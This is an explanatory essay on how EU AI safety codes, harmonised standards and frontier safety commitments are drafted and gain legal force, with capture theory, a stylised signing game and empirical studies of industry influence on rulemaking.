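# Who writes co-regulatory AI safety codes, and whether it matters

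## What AI safety codes are and how they gain legal force

An AI safety code is a written set of practices that AI developers follow, or promise to follow, to keep their systems from causing serious harm. A code may cover which dangerous abilities a developer tests for before releasing a model, how it protects the model against theft, and how quickly it reports an accident. Legislators rarely settle such details. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, obliges the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. The Act contains little on how many tests this requires or who should run them, so someone other than the legislators has to specify these details.

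Three kinds of text mainly serve this purpose. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop models able to do many different tasks, such as large language models, and place them on the market. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to give detail to an EU law. Frontier safety commitments are public promises by the developers of the most capable models to assess and limit severe risks. The three kinds differ in the mix of company staff, academics and officials who write them and in their legal weight.

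### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

The ways of making such rules differ in who writes them, who approves them, and what happens to a company that breaks them.

In direct regulation, a legislature or public authority writes and adopts the rule, and breaking it brings a penalty. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), for example, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU banned AI systems meant for generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies could lobby over the wording, but legislators wrote it. In self-regulation, companies write the rule, approve it and decide the consequences of breaking it. A breach mostly harms their reputation, unless another law, such as one on misleading advertising, covers the broken promise. In co-regulation, a law sets the aims, industry or other private parties help write the detailed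 rules, and a public body approves or enforces them.

People use the labels "self-regulation" and "co-regulation" loosely. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a legal commentary written while the Code was still in draft, quotes a definition of self-regulation that includes "voluntary agreements with economic actors, social players, NGOs and organized groups". That definition would cover many texts that other lawyers call co-regulation. The answers to the three questions are more informative than the label, and they can differ between neighbouring duties in one law. Providers must publish a summary of the content they trained a model on, and *Article 56*, in the artificialintelligenceact.eu edition, lists the summary's level of detail among the subjects for a code of practice. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, wrote the template for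 the summary, and every provider has to use it. Providers must also have a copyright policy, and outside experts wrote a chapter of the Code on that duty, which providers may decline to sign.

### The Code under the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models generally and covers technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and the training summary. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* links the Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters to Article 53 and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. A company can sign one chapter without the others. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has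 to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite all providers to help draw up a code, and civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". In practice, independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code. A finished code has no legal effect until a public body assesses whether it covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, had both given the Code positive adequacy assessments by 1 August 2025, three weeks after it was published.

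Article 53(4), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets a signatory rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard appears. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. *Article 55.2*, in the myctrl.tools edition, applies the same rule to models with systemic risk. Signing is therefore voluntary, but the underlying duty binds providers whether or not they sign.

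Following the Code is evidence of compliance, but not conclusive proof. The Commission can still conclude that a signatory that kept every commitment left a systemic risk unaddressed. Some early readers expected the Code to carry more legal weight. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, for example, described signatories of an adequate code as enjoying a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council of the EU have since ruled out that reading, writing in recital 41 of the Omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

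The Code also affects fines. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. The provider must have intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to give the Commission correct information, failed to carry out a measure it requested, or denied it access to a model for evaluation.

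Breaking the Code is not itself one of the grounds for a fine. A signatory that ignores a commitment can therefore be fined only if the Commission also finds one of those grounds, most likely an infringement of the Act, and the broken commitment may be good evidence of that infringement. The Commission must consider commitments under a code when it sets the amount, but the legislators did not specify whether they should raise or lower it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* treats the clause as a way to reduce fines, but warns elsewhere that signatories might pay more for violating what they signed.

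### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Until July 2026 the Commission could use a stronger tool, an implementing act, to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of the member states. It was unclear what "general validity" meant. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compared it with German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to a whole sector. On this reading, the Code would have bound companies that refused to sign it. The commentary also allowed for a narrower reading, based on EU data protection law, in which general validity concerned only the code's territorial reach.

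The legislators deleted this power in the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Their reason, again in recital 41, was that a text with so little legal effect does not need an implementing act. They also changed who assesses whether a code is adequate. Under the old wording of Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu prints alongside the new, the AI Office and the Board made the assessment jointly. Now the Commission makes it, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". Since the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, the change reduces the role of the Board, through which member states now advise on the assessment instead of jointly making it.

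Articles 53, 55 and 101 stayed as they were, which leaves some untidiness. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still contain the words "approved code of practice", although the procedure for formal approval is gone. Recital 41 fills the gap: providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently a slip for 55(2).)

The fallback rule in Article 56(9) also survived. It allows the Commission to issue common rules for Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. A code was in place by the deadline, so the Commission can now use this power only after a finding of inadequacy, and even then it is not required to.

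The Commission can replace an inadequate code with binding rules, but it cannot apply a code to a company that declines to sign it. It has to enforce Articles 53 and 55 directly against such a company, using the powers it has held since August 2026.

### Harmonised standards

Legislators intended the Code as a stopgap until standards arrive, and a standard would carry more weight.

The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission sets out the legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act, the Commission sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes the text. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join the committee through their national standards bodies. According to the Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards, its officials attend as counsellors and observers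 but do not draft. Once the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission checks its substance against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to requirements of the law.

Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat the company as complying with the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Suppose a standard calls for a robustness test on 1,000 inputs, and a system passes the test but fails in use. The authority would have to show that the testing was insufficient, whereas without the standard the company would have to show that it was sufficient.

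If the standards bodies fail to produce an adequate standard, the Commission can write the rules itself, which *Article 41*, in the artificialintelligenceact.eu edition, calls common specifications. It can do so only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, or produced something that departs from the request or deals poorly with fundamental rights. *Article 41 common specifications* also requires that no standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable period, and that the Commission consult the Act's advisory forum while drafting. A company that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity, including for general-purpose models, according to the text on activeMind.legal.

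So far, though, the European Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems, such as AI that schools or courts use, or AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. Its request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. In the Omnibus, the legislators ordered the Commission to make further requests, but these also concern high-risk systems, where the AI Act overlaps with product safety law. The Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models to replace the Code, which is nominally temporary. Under Article 41, it would have to request one before it could adopt common specifications for those models. Even the standards for high-risk systems are late, and the legislators have postponed the duties they support to December 2027 and August 2028.

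### Frontier safety commitments

AI companies can make frontier safety commitments without a law requiring them. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, which states the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

The company usually writes its own framework, sets the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, chooses the tests, and decides whether the results cross the threshold. It can also rewrite the framework when a result is inconvenient. For example, a company might commit to holding back any model that gives "significant" help to someone building a biological weapon. Its own staff would decide how much help is significant, and outsiders might never see the test results. No public body has to approve the framework, and the Seoul commitments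 provide no binding rule to replace a poor one.

Public law has begun to apply to some of the safety frameworks that companies write. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to writing a framework and giving the AI Office access to it. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties for violations. In both cases the company still writes the framework, but someone else can act on its contents.

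| Instrument | Who holds the pen | Who approves | Legal effect | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Independent experts whom the AI Office appointed, with input from providers and others | The Commission, after hearing the Board, by an adequacy assessment; each provider then chooses whether to sign | Signatories may use it to demonstrate compliance; no presumption of conformity; the Commission considers it when setting fines | Common rules by implementing act, if the AI Office finds the code inadequate |
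| Harmonised standard | Experts in JTC 21 | The standards bodies adopt it; the Commission reviews and cites it | Presumption of conformity | Common specifications by implementing act, if a requested standard fails to arrive or falls short |
| Frontier safety commitment | The company | The company | Usually none, unless another law attaches to the document | Usually none |

### What counts as weakening

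Judging whether drafters change what these texts require takes a definition of weakening. From here on, "weakening" means a change to a text that lowers what a company must do, makes a breach harder to show, or removes an outside check. The examples that follow are invented.

A weaker duty is the easiest change to spot. For example, a draft might require experts to spend 200 hours trying to get instructions for a chemical weapon out of a model before the model is released, while the final text requires only 40.

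Softer wording makes a breach harder to show, even when the duty appears unchanged. Suppose a draft code says "report a serious incident within three days" and the final text says "report a serious incident promptly, where appropriate". A company that reports after three weeks would clearly have breached the draft, but under the final text its lawyers could argue at length that it had complied. This sort of change is easy to defend in a drafting meeting because a company that always meant to report within three days will behave the same way under either version.

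Revising a code can remove an outside check even if the safety tests and pass mark stay the same. For example, a draft might require an independent laboratory to repeat a company's tests, while the final version has a separate team inside the company repeat them. Nobody without a stake in the release date would then see the results.

A change can meet this definition and still be sensible. If experts never find anything new after the first 40 hours, the other 160 were unnecessary. Some cuts don't weaken a duty at all, such as replacing a ten-page form with a two-page one that collects the same facts. A single revision can also weaken a duty in one way and strengthen it in another, for example by dropping the independent laboratory while adding a firm deadline. Anyone comparing drafts then has to record both changes and judge which matters more.

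The effect of a weak clause depends on whether it is in a cited standard or in the Code. In a cited standard it directly limits enforcement, because the authority has to prove that following the standard was insufficient. In the Code it leaves the Commission legally free to demand more under Article 55, but the Commission has announced that with signatories it will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code, so the wording determines much of what it will check. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that both instruments carry a risk, because wide discretion for providers and industry's part in standard-setting could dilute the constraints on AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human supervision. The paper infers this from how the Act distributes the work, and whether drafters with a stake in the text actually weaken it is a separate empirical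 question.

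## Theory: when the author of a code changes its content

Companies that help write a safety code have a reason to make it easy to comply with. Four bodies of theory, all older than AI codes, describe when companies are likely to succeed at this, but they differ on how much it matters who writes the code.

### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, because a rule worth millions to the industry may cost each voter only a few dollars. The industry therefore pays for a campaign, while few voters ever hear of the rule. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads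 were good, and where rail journeys were long, since trucks took little long-distance business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let trucks serving only one railway station carry twice the load of trucks serving two or more, which competed with the trains.

Critics of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, thought it favoured the railways. Stigler thought the only remedy was to change the commission's political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the railways, not to lecture the commissioners or the people who appointed them, as the critics' complaints implied. By the same logic, replacing company drafters with professors would achieve little if the officials who approve a code still needed the companies' goodwill.

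Capture can also make rules stricter. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because they would have to share the subsidies with newcomers. A large AI developer might therefore welcome costly testing requirements that a small rival could not afford.

Weakening is closer to what Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call "corrosive capture", in which organised firms make a rule less stringent or less costly for themselves than legislators intended or the public interest requires. Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture has to say in refutable terms what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They also have to show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and that this plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

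Some well-known evidence falls short of this. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railway president that the Interstate Commerce Commission would become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, companies make a rule less useful than it could be, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture. So company influence on a code doesn't prove that the code is worthless.

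### Information capture

Carpenter and Moss count something as capture only if a company means to bend the rule. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how companies can dominate a rule without intending to. Her main case is American environmental rule-making, where the agency must consider every comment, however long or technical. Well-funded companies send letters, data and follow-up memoranda for years, and can back them with a threat to sue. Every new technical issue raises the cost of keeping up. Public interest groups have small budgets and donors to satisfy, so they drop out, sometimes halfway through, and the officials then hear from only one side.

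On this account, officials' loyalties offer limited protection. Officials who are determined to resist may still lose, and those who are short of time may be relieved to let industry write the rule. The outcome depends on who has the resources to keep reading and replying, and the effect should be strongest on technical clauses that are hard to explain to donors or journalists. Some of the pressure comes from American law, but any small group that has to write a technical code in a few months will also run short of time.

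### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the idea that firms regulate themselves when the state credibly threatens to regulate them. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Heritier and Eckert (2008) used this idea to study self-regulation by European industry. If the idea is right, company drafters may write a demanding code because a lax one would bring legislation. Who writes the code would then matter a great deal only once the threat was no longer credible.

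The threat of legislation doesn't always work. Meyer studied self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road. The European Commission's threat to legislate did not have the predicted effect there, even though companies found it very credible and public bodies had a comparatively high degree of control over the private process.

The threat of legislation may also be weaker than it looks. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, treats the threatened law as open to lobbying, so companies can try to influence it as well as the code. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger, in which case there was never much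 of a threat.

### Adverse selection

A voluntary code can also attract companies that want to disguise a poor record, which economists call adverse selection. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that this may happen when an association can't keep poor performers out. Members may also adopt the code on paper and skip the work, which is moral hazard. King and Lenox describe such a code as a "smoke screen". It makes good and bad companies look alike, whereas outsiders could learn something from the differences if each company responded to public pressure in its own way.

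This suggests that an industry author's most important clauses are those on admission, checking and expulsion. King and Lenox also set out the opposing view, that new norms, the exchange of good methods and embarrassment in front of other chief executives can improve conduct without formal penalties.

### A signing game

A small model shows how the threat and the decision to join affect each other. Let s be the strictness of a code, measured by what it costs a company to follow. Let k be what a company expects to lose by staying out, for example through closer scrutiny or fewer customers. A company signs if s is no greater than k. Using invented numbers, suppose three companies have k = 4, 6 and 9, and total protection is s times the number of signatories.

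With s = 4, all three companies sign and total protection is 12. With s = 6, two sign and the total is still 12. With s = 9, only one signs and the total is 9. Values in between are never best, because the drafter could raise s to the next k without losing a signatory. So even a drafter with no ties to the industry can't get more than 12. The drafter must either write a code mild enough for the company with least to lose or go ahead without it. Companies do sometimes refuse to sign, as Meta did with the Code.

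Now suppose a credible fallback rule makes staying out more costly and raises each k by 3, to 7, 9 and 12.

| Strictness s | Signatories, no fallback | Protection, no fallback | Signatories, with fallback | Protection, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The best code is now s = 7, which all three companies sign, for a total of 21. If company staff wrote the code and chose s = 2, the total would be 6. An independent drafter would raise it to 12, and the fallback would then add another 9, so the fallback may matter more than who writes the code.

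But if company staff still wrote the code and chose s = 2, the fallback would add nothing, because all three companies would sign without it. The fallback makes a stricter code possible, but someone still has to insist on one, such as an independent drafter or a public body that refuses to approve anything below s = 7.

In the EU, direct enforcement of Article 55 against non-signatories raises k, while the fallback rule in Article 56(9), which depends on a finding that the code is inadequate, mainly puts pressure on drafters over what the code says.

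A threat against a whole industry also encourages free riding. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants a total of 16 and will tax both firms if they miss it. If both cut to 8, each earns $96. If only one takes part, it has to cut to 6 and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 and earns $100. If neither takes part, the tax leaves each with $64. Exactly one firm therefore takes part. It would prefer that the other firm did so instead, but $84 is better than $64. If the regulator wants a total of 12, the lone participant earns $36, the same as under the tax, so the agreement may collapse.

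In this example, one firm's extra effort makes up for the other's refusal. This is often not true in AI safety, because careful testing by one developer does not reduce the danger from a model that another releases untested.

### Testing the model

The result of the signing game depends on several assumptions, one of which is that all companies matter equally. Suppose there is no fallback and the company with k = 9 builds the most dangerous models, so its signature counts three times as much as each of the others. Then s = 4 gives 20, s = 6 gives 24 and s = 9 gives 27, and the drafter should write the strict code even though the other two companies won't sign it. If the dangerous company is the one with k = 4, the mild code gives 20 and the stricter ones give 12 and 9.

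The model also assumes that a company outside the code provides no protection, but the AI Act binds such a company anyway. If direct enforcement secured 3 units of protection from each non-signatory, s = 6 and s = 9 would both give 15, and the code that everyone signs would give the least, 12. A drafter therefore has less need to make concessions for signatures when the underlying law works better.

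Finally, the threat has to be believable. If companies think the state has only a 50% chance of carrying it out, each k rises by 1.5 instead of 3. The best code is then s = 5.5, for a total of 16.5.

### Where authorship still matters

In the model, everyone can see how strict the code is and what each company would lose by staying out. Real drafters can see neither, so whoever writes the text has more influence than in the model.

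Vague wording hides how strict a code is. King and Lenox give an example from Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, which required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. A company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A clause like this can look like s = 7 to the public but cost a company less than s = 4 would.

Companies can also exaggerate how ready they are to walk away, often by claiming that a requirement would cost too much. Suppose the fallback is in place, and the company whose true k is 7 says it will refuse anything above 6.1. A drafter who believes this will give in, because that yields 18.3, while setting s = 9 and going ahead with the other two yields 18. A claim of 5 would backfire, because giving in would then yield only 15 and the drafter would go ahead without the company. Modest exaggeration therefore benefits the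 company, unless the drafter has engineers who can check the figures. An industry drafter may know the true figure but have no reason to reveal it. If all three companies exaggerate together, perhaps through a trade association, the drafter also loses the option of going ahead without one of them.

Who verifies compliance also matters. If companies check their own compliance, one that doesn't intend to comply can sign a code of any strictness with little consequence, so the number of signatories goes up without any increase in protection.

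### The case for industry drafting

Companies know things that officials don't. Kidd (2022) argues in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections* that the difficulty of gathering knowledge spread among many people, which Austrian economists call the knowledge problem, affects an industry regulating itself less than it affects a government. The FTC, the American competition and consumer protection agency, similarly says that antitrust enforcers grew more accepting of self-regulation because they had "neither the resources nor the expertise" to fine-tune every market.

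For example, outside drafters might require a developer to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons with a fixed set of questions. The developer's engineers might know that the training data included similar questions, which would make the score meaningless, and could suggest a better test that costs the same.

If industry expertise cut the cost of each unit of protection by a third in the signing game, the three companies would accept codes of up to 6, 9 and 13.5 units, and the best total without any fallback would rise from 12 to 18. That gain depends on someone using the saving to ask for more protection. Company drafters could instead leave the code at 4 units and comply more cheaply. Kidd also warns that industry members have their own interests when they regulate themselves.

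Companies' expertise is therefore a better reason to let them help design the tests than to let them decide how much protection is enough. Officials could collect the same knowledge through written comments, but Wagner shows that well-funded companies can come to dominate the comment process.

### Predictions

Together, these theories lead to four predictions that evidence can test.

1. If access to the drafters gives companies influence, final texts should move towards what companies asked for more often than towards what other groups asked for. The gap should be widest on technical points, where poorly funded groups have dropped out.
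2. If the power to walk away matters more than the pen, independent drafters should also soften a code, mainly in the clauses that important companies refuse to accept. Codes with a credible fallback should end up stricter than similar codes without one.
3. Weakening should show up less in the headline duties than in vague wording, exceptions for cost, and the choice of who verifies.
4. Where a code has no outside checks or penalties, companies that sign should behave no better than similar companies that don't, and poor performers may be especially keen to join.

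## Statistical studies: whether business access changes public rules

To test whether final texts move towards what companies asked for, researchers need many rules and a record of who asked for what. AI codes are too few and too new for this. American agencies and the European Commission have produced thousands of rules and publish many of the comments they receive, so most of the large-sample evidence concerns binding rules on subjects such as air pollution and car tyres.

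### Scoring winners and losers

Many of these studies use some form of preference attainment, which estimates a group's influence by comparing what it asked for with what the final text says. Researchers place each group's request on a scale, add the final rule and a starting point, and check whether the rule ended up closer to the group than the starting point was. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, write this as:

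s = |x − R| − |x − O|

Here x is what the group wants, O is the outcome, and R is the reversion point, the policy that would apply if nobody agreed on a new rule. A positive s means the group gained.

Suppose a draft rule requires 80 hours of outside testing before a company releases a model. Companies ask for 20 hours, campaigners ask for 100, and the final rule requires 50. Without a rule there would be no outside testing, so the reversion point, R, is 0. Each group's score is the distance from its request to R minus the distance from its request to the final rule. The companies score 20 − 30 = −10 and the campaigners score 100 − 50 = 50. If the draft replaces R as the starting point, the companies score 60 − 30 = 30 and the campaigners score 20 − 50 = −30.

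| Starting point | Companies (ask for 20 hours) | Campaigners (ask for 100 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (0 hours) | −10 | +50 |
| The draft (80 hours) | +30 | −30 |

Both rows are correct because the companies are worse off than with no rule but better off than under the draft. Only the comparison with the draft can reveal weakening, but the comparison with no rule shows whether the weakened text still achieves something.

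A good score doesn't prove influence, because a group may be lucky. Officials might have cut the 80 hours to 50 because too few laboratories could do the work, and the companies would still score 30 without having persuaded anyone. Dür and colleagues therefore use the term "success" instead of "influence". They argue that luck alone should not favour one type of group over another across many issues. Their argument addresses random luck, but not the possibility that officials already wanted the same things as one type of group.

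Groups may also exaggerate their positions. Suppose the companies already pay for 50 hours of outside testing and want their rivals to do the same, but ask for 20 as an opening bid. If the final rule requires 50, they get what they wanted, which is worth 50 compared with no rule, but their stated request gives them a score of −10. Better records would not fix this. Dür and colleagues checked 251 of their estimates against papers that groups had submitted and found close agreement, but a group that exaggerates to officials will probably exaggerate in its papers too.

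Finally, officials may make concessions before they publish a draft. If they publish a draft of 50 hours because they expect companies to object to 80, the final rule matches the draft and everyone scores zero for influence. Officials can also publish a draft of 80 hours while planning to settle for 50, which makes the companies appear to have won a concession.

### American agencies

An American agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared the changes commenters wanted with the changes agencies made between the proposed and final rules. Business comments had an important influence on the final rules, while other comments did not. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share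 of the comments.

These were mostly obscure rules that drew about 40 comments each, so the result may not hold for rules that journalists and legislators follow closely. A business comment may also succeed because it is right, for example when it corrects a mistake about how a machine works.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) also examined contacts made before rules were proposed. It covered all 90 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on toxic air pollution from particular industries. Before each proposal, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then sent 81% of the formal comments. Public interest groups sent 4% and did not comment on about half of the rules.

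The EPA made an average of 13 significant changes to each rule after receiving comments, and 83% of the changes weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

The 83% figure is less reliable than it looks. Law students coded the changes from the EPA's own summaries, and they often disagreed. The reliability score for changes that strengthened a rule was 0.36, well below the 0.75 that Wagner and colleagues considered adequate. The students counted the removal of a requirement as weakening even if the requirement had protected nobody, and they could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. The EPA rarely named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes, but so did rules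 with more comments from public interest groups, because the two kinds of comment rose together.

The contacts before the proposal show access but not its effect, since nobody knows what the EPA would have proposed without them. An official at one company described spending about nine months on a 300-page document that included a complete draft regulation, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really started work. The official said this had "a tremendous impact". People who lobby have reason to overrate their own work, but the account shows that a company can write a first draft even when the law gives that job to an agency.

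Companies can also seek changes after an agency has finished drafting a rule. Haeder and Yackee studied the White House office that reviews rules before publication. *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reports that more lobbying there was associated with larger changes to rules and that the process tended to favour business. Lobbyists may also concentrate on rules that were already likely to change, which could explain part of the association.

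The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered many new financial rules after the financial crisis. *Presence and Influence in Lobbying* (Ban and You, 2019) tracked more than 2,900 organisations that lobbied Congress over the act or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its rules. The SEC was more likely to cite an organisation in a final rule if it had met with the SEC or hired former SEC employees.

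But an agency can cite a comment without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect themselves in court.

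*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the wording of comments and final rules. Its dataset has 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies, including the SEC and other financial regulators. The researchers used language models to match comments to provisions that agencies had changed or added. Agencies had adopted the comment's wording in about 11% of matches with changed provisions and 26% of matches with added ones. These averages cover all commenters, so they show that comments can affect a rule's text, but not whether companies have more influence than other commenters.

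### European laws

Klüver's *Die Macht der Informationen* (2012) studied 2,696 interest groups and 56 European Commission proposals. A program called Wordfish used word frequencies to place each group's submission, the Commission's early draft, its formal proposal and the final law on a single scale. Klüver counted a group as successful if the text moved closer to the group's submission.

A group's success depended on its coalition, which Klüver defined as all the groups that wanted to move the draft in the same direction, whether or not they worked together. While the Commission was preparing its proposal, the odds of success for a coalition's members rose by 2.2% for each extra percentage point of the total information that the coalition supplied. At that rate, the odds are about 55% higher for members of a coalition that supplies 60% of the information than for members of one that supplies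 40%. Companies did not do significantly better or worse than groups campaigning for a cause.

That last result compares companies with campaigners whose coalitions supplied equal shares of the information, so companies may still win more often if they can afford to supply more. The measure of information was also crude. Klüver counted words, so a long, poor submission counted for more than a short, good one. Members of a coalition usually won or lost together, so the 2,696 groups provide far fewer than 2,696 independent tests. In *Book Review*, which covers Klüver's later book on the same data, Voltolini (2013) adds that the method misses groups that lobby without answering public consultations.

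Dür and colleagues found that business usually does worse than citizen groups. They interviewed Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010 and asked them to place 1,043 lobbying actors on scales covering 112 disputed issues. On tyre noise, for example, tyre and car makers wanted no new reduction, while environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres. The final limits ranged from 70 to 74 decibels, depending on the tyre's width. An official placed this outcome three-quarters of the way from the manufacturers' position to the environmental groups' position, so the manufacturers scored −75 and the environmental groups 75.

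Across all the issues, 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of business actors gained and 44% lost. These scores are measured from the reversion point, which is what would have happened without a new law. More than a third of the business actors wanted exactly that outcome, so they could not gain, although excluding them did not change the findings. Business actors also tended to end up closer to the final law than citizen groups did. They may have lost compared with no new law while still winning concessions relative to the Commission's proposal, like the companies in the testing example. Wagner and colleagues measured changes from the proposal, so both studies can be right.

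Business did about as well as citizen groups when interest groups disagreed little, and at least as well when the European Parliament was consulted but could not block the law. But Dür and colleagues mostly chose proposals that had appeared in at least two of five leading newspapers, so their sample over-represents the public disputes in which business does worst. Yackee and Yackee studied obscure rules, so their sample over-represents cases in which business does better.

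Dür and colleagues also start from the Commission's proposal, so they can miss influence exerted before it. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall note that lobbyists who shape an EU policy early find their preferences much better reflected in the resulting law.

### Negotiated rule-making

In negotiated rule-making, an American agency brings companies, campaigners and other affected groups together to agree on a proposal before the usual comment period. This resembles the joint drafting of a code more than ordinary rule-making does. Supporters expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits, since people should be less likely to sue over a text they helped write.

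*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese 1997) compared negotiated rules with ordinary ones and found that negotiation saved no appreciable time. People also challenged the EPA's negotiated rules in court at least as often as its other rules. There were few negotiated rules to study, and agencies had chosen which ones to negotiate, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Even so, the comparison gives little support to the idea that companies will accept a rule because they helped negotiate it.

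### Research on AI policy

Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as company comments of the same length. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

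The paper finds little sign that public comments alone lead to information capture. But it counted citations, so it would miss a company's unpublished test results. It also measured what commenters sent, not whether agencies changed anything in response. In the EPA study, the imbalance was far greater in private contacts before the agency proposed a rule than in public comments.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen said companies influence policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too much over others. The interviews help researchers decide which kinds of influence to study, but they record what experts believe and can't show that companies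 changed a particular rule.

Industry influence through academia would also make statistical studies harder to interpret, because most of them sort people into types such as "business" and "university". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reported that five of the seventeen authors on a prominent paper about evidence-based AI policy, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed industry affiliations. A study that treated such a paper as purely academic would understate industry's role.

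Language models can now code thousands of AI policy texts cheaply, but the scores can still measure the wrong thing, a problem named in the title of *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026). The scoring instructions in that paper include a scale for how much concern a text expresses about AI safety. A company could score highly by discussing accidents at length while opposing every binding test. To measure preference attainment, the model would have to identify what the company wants the rule to require.

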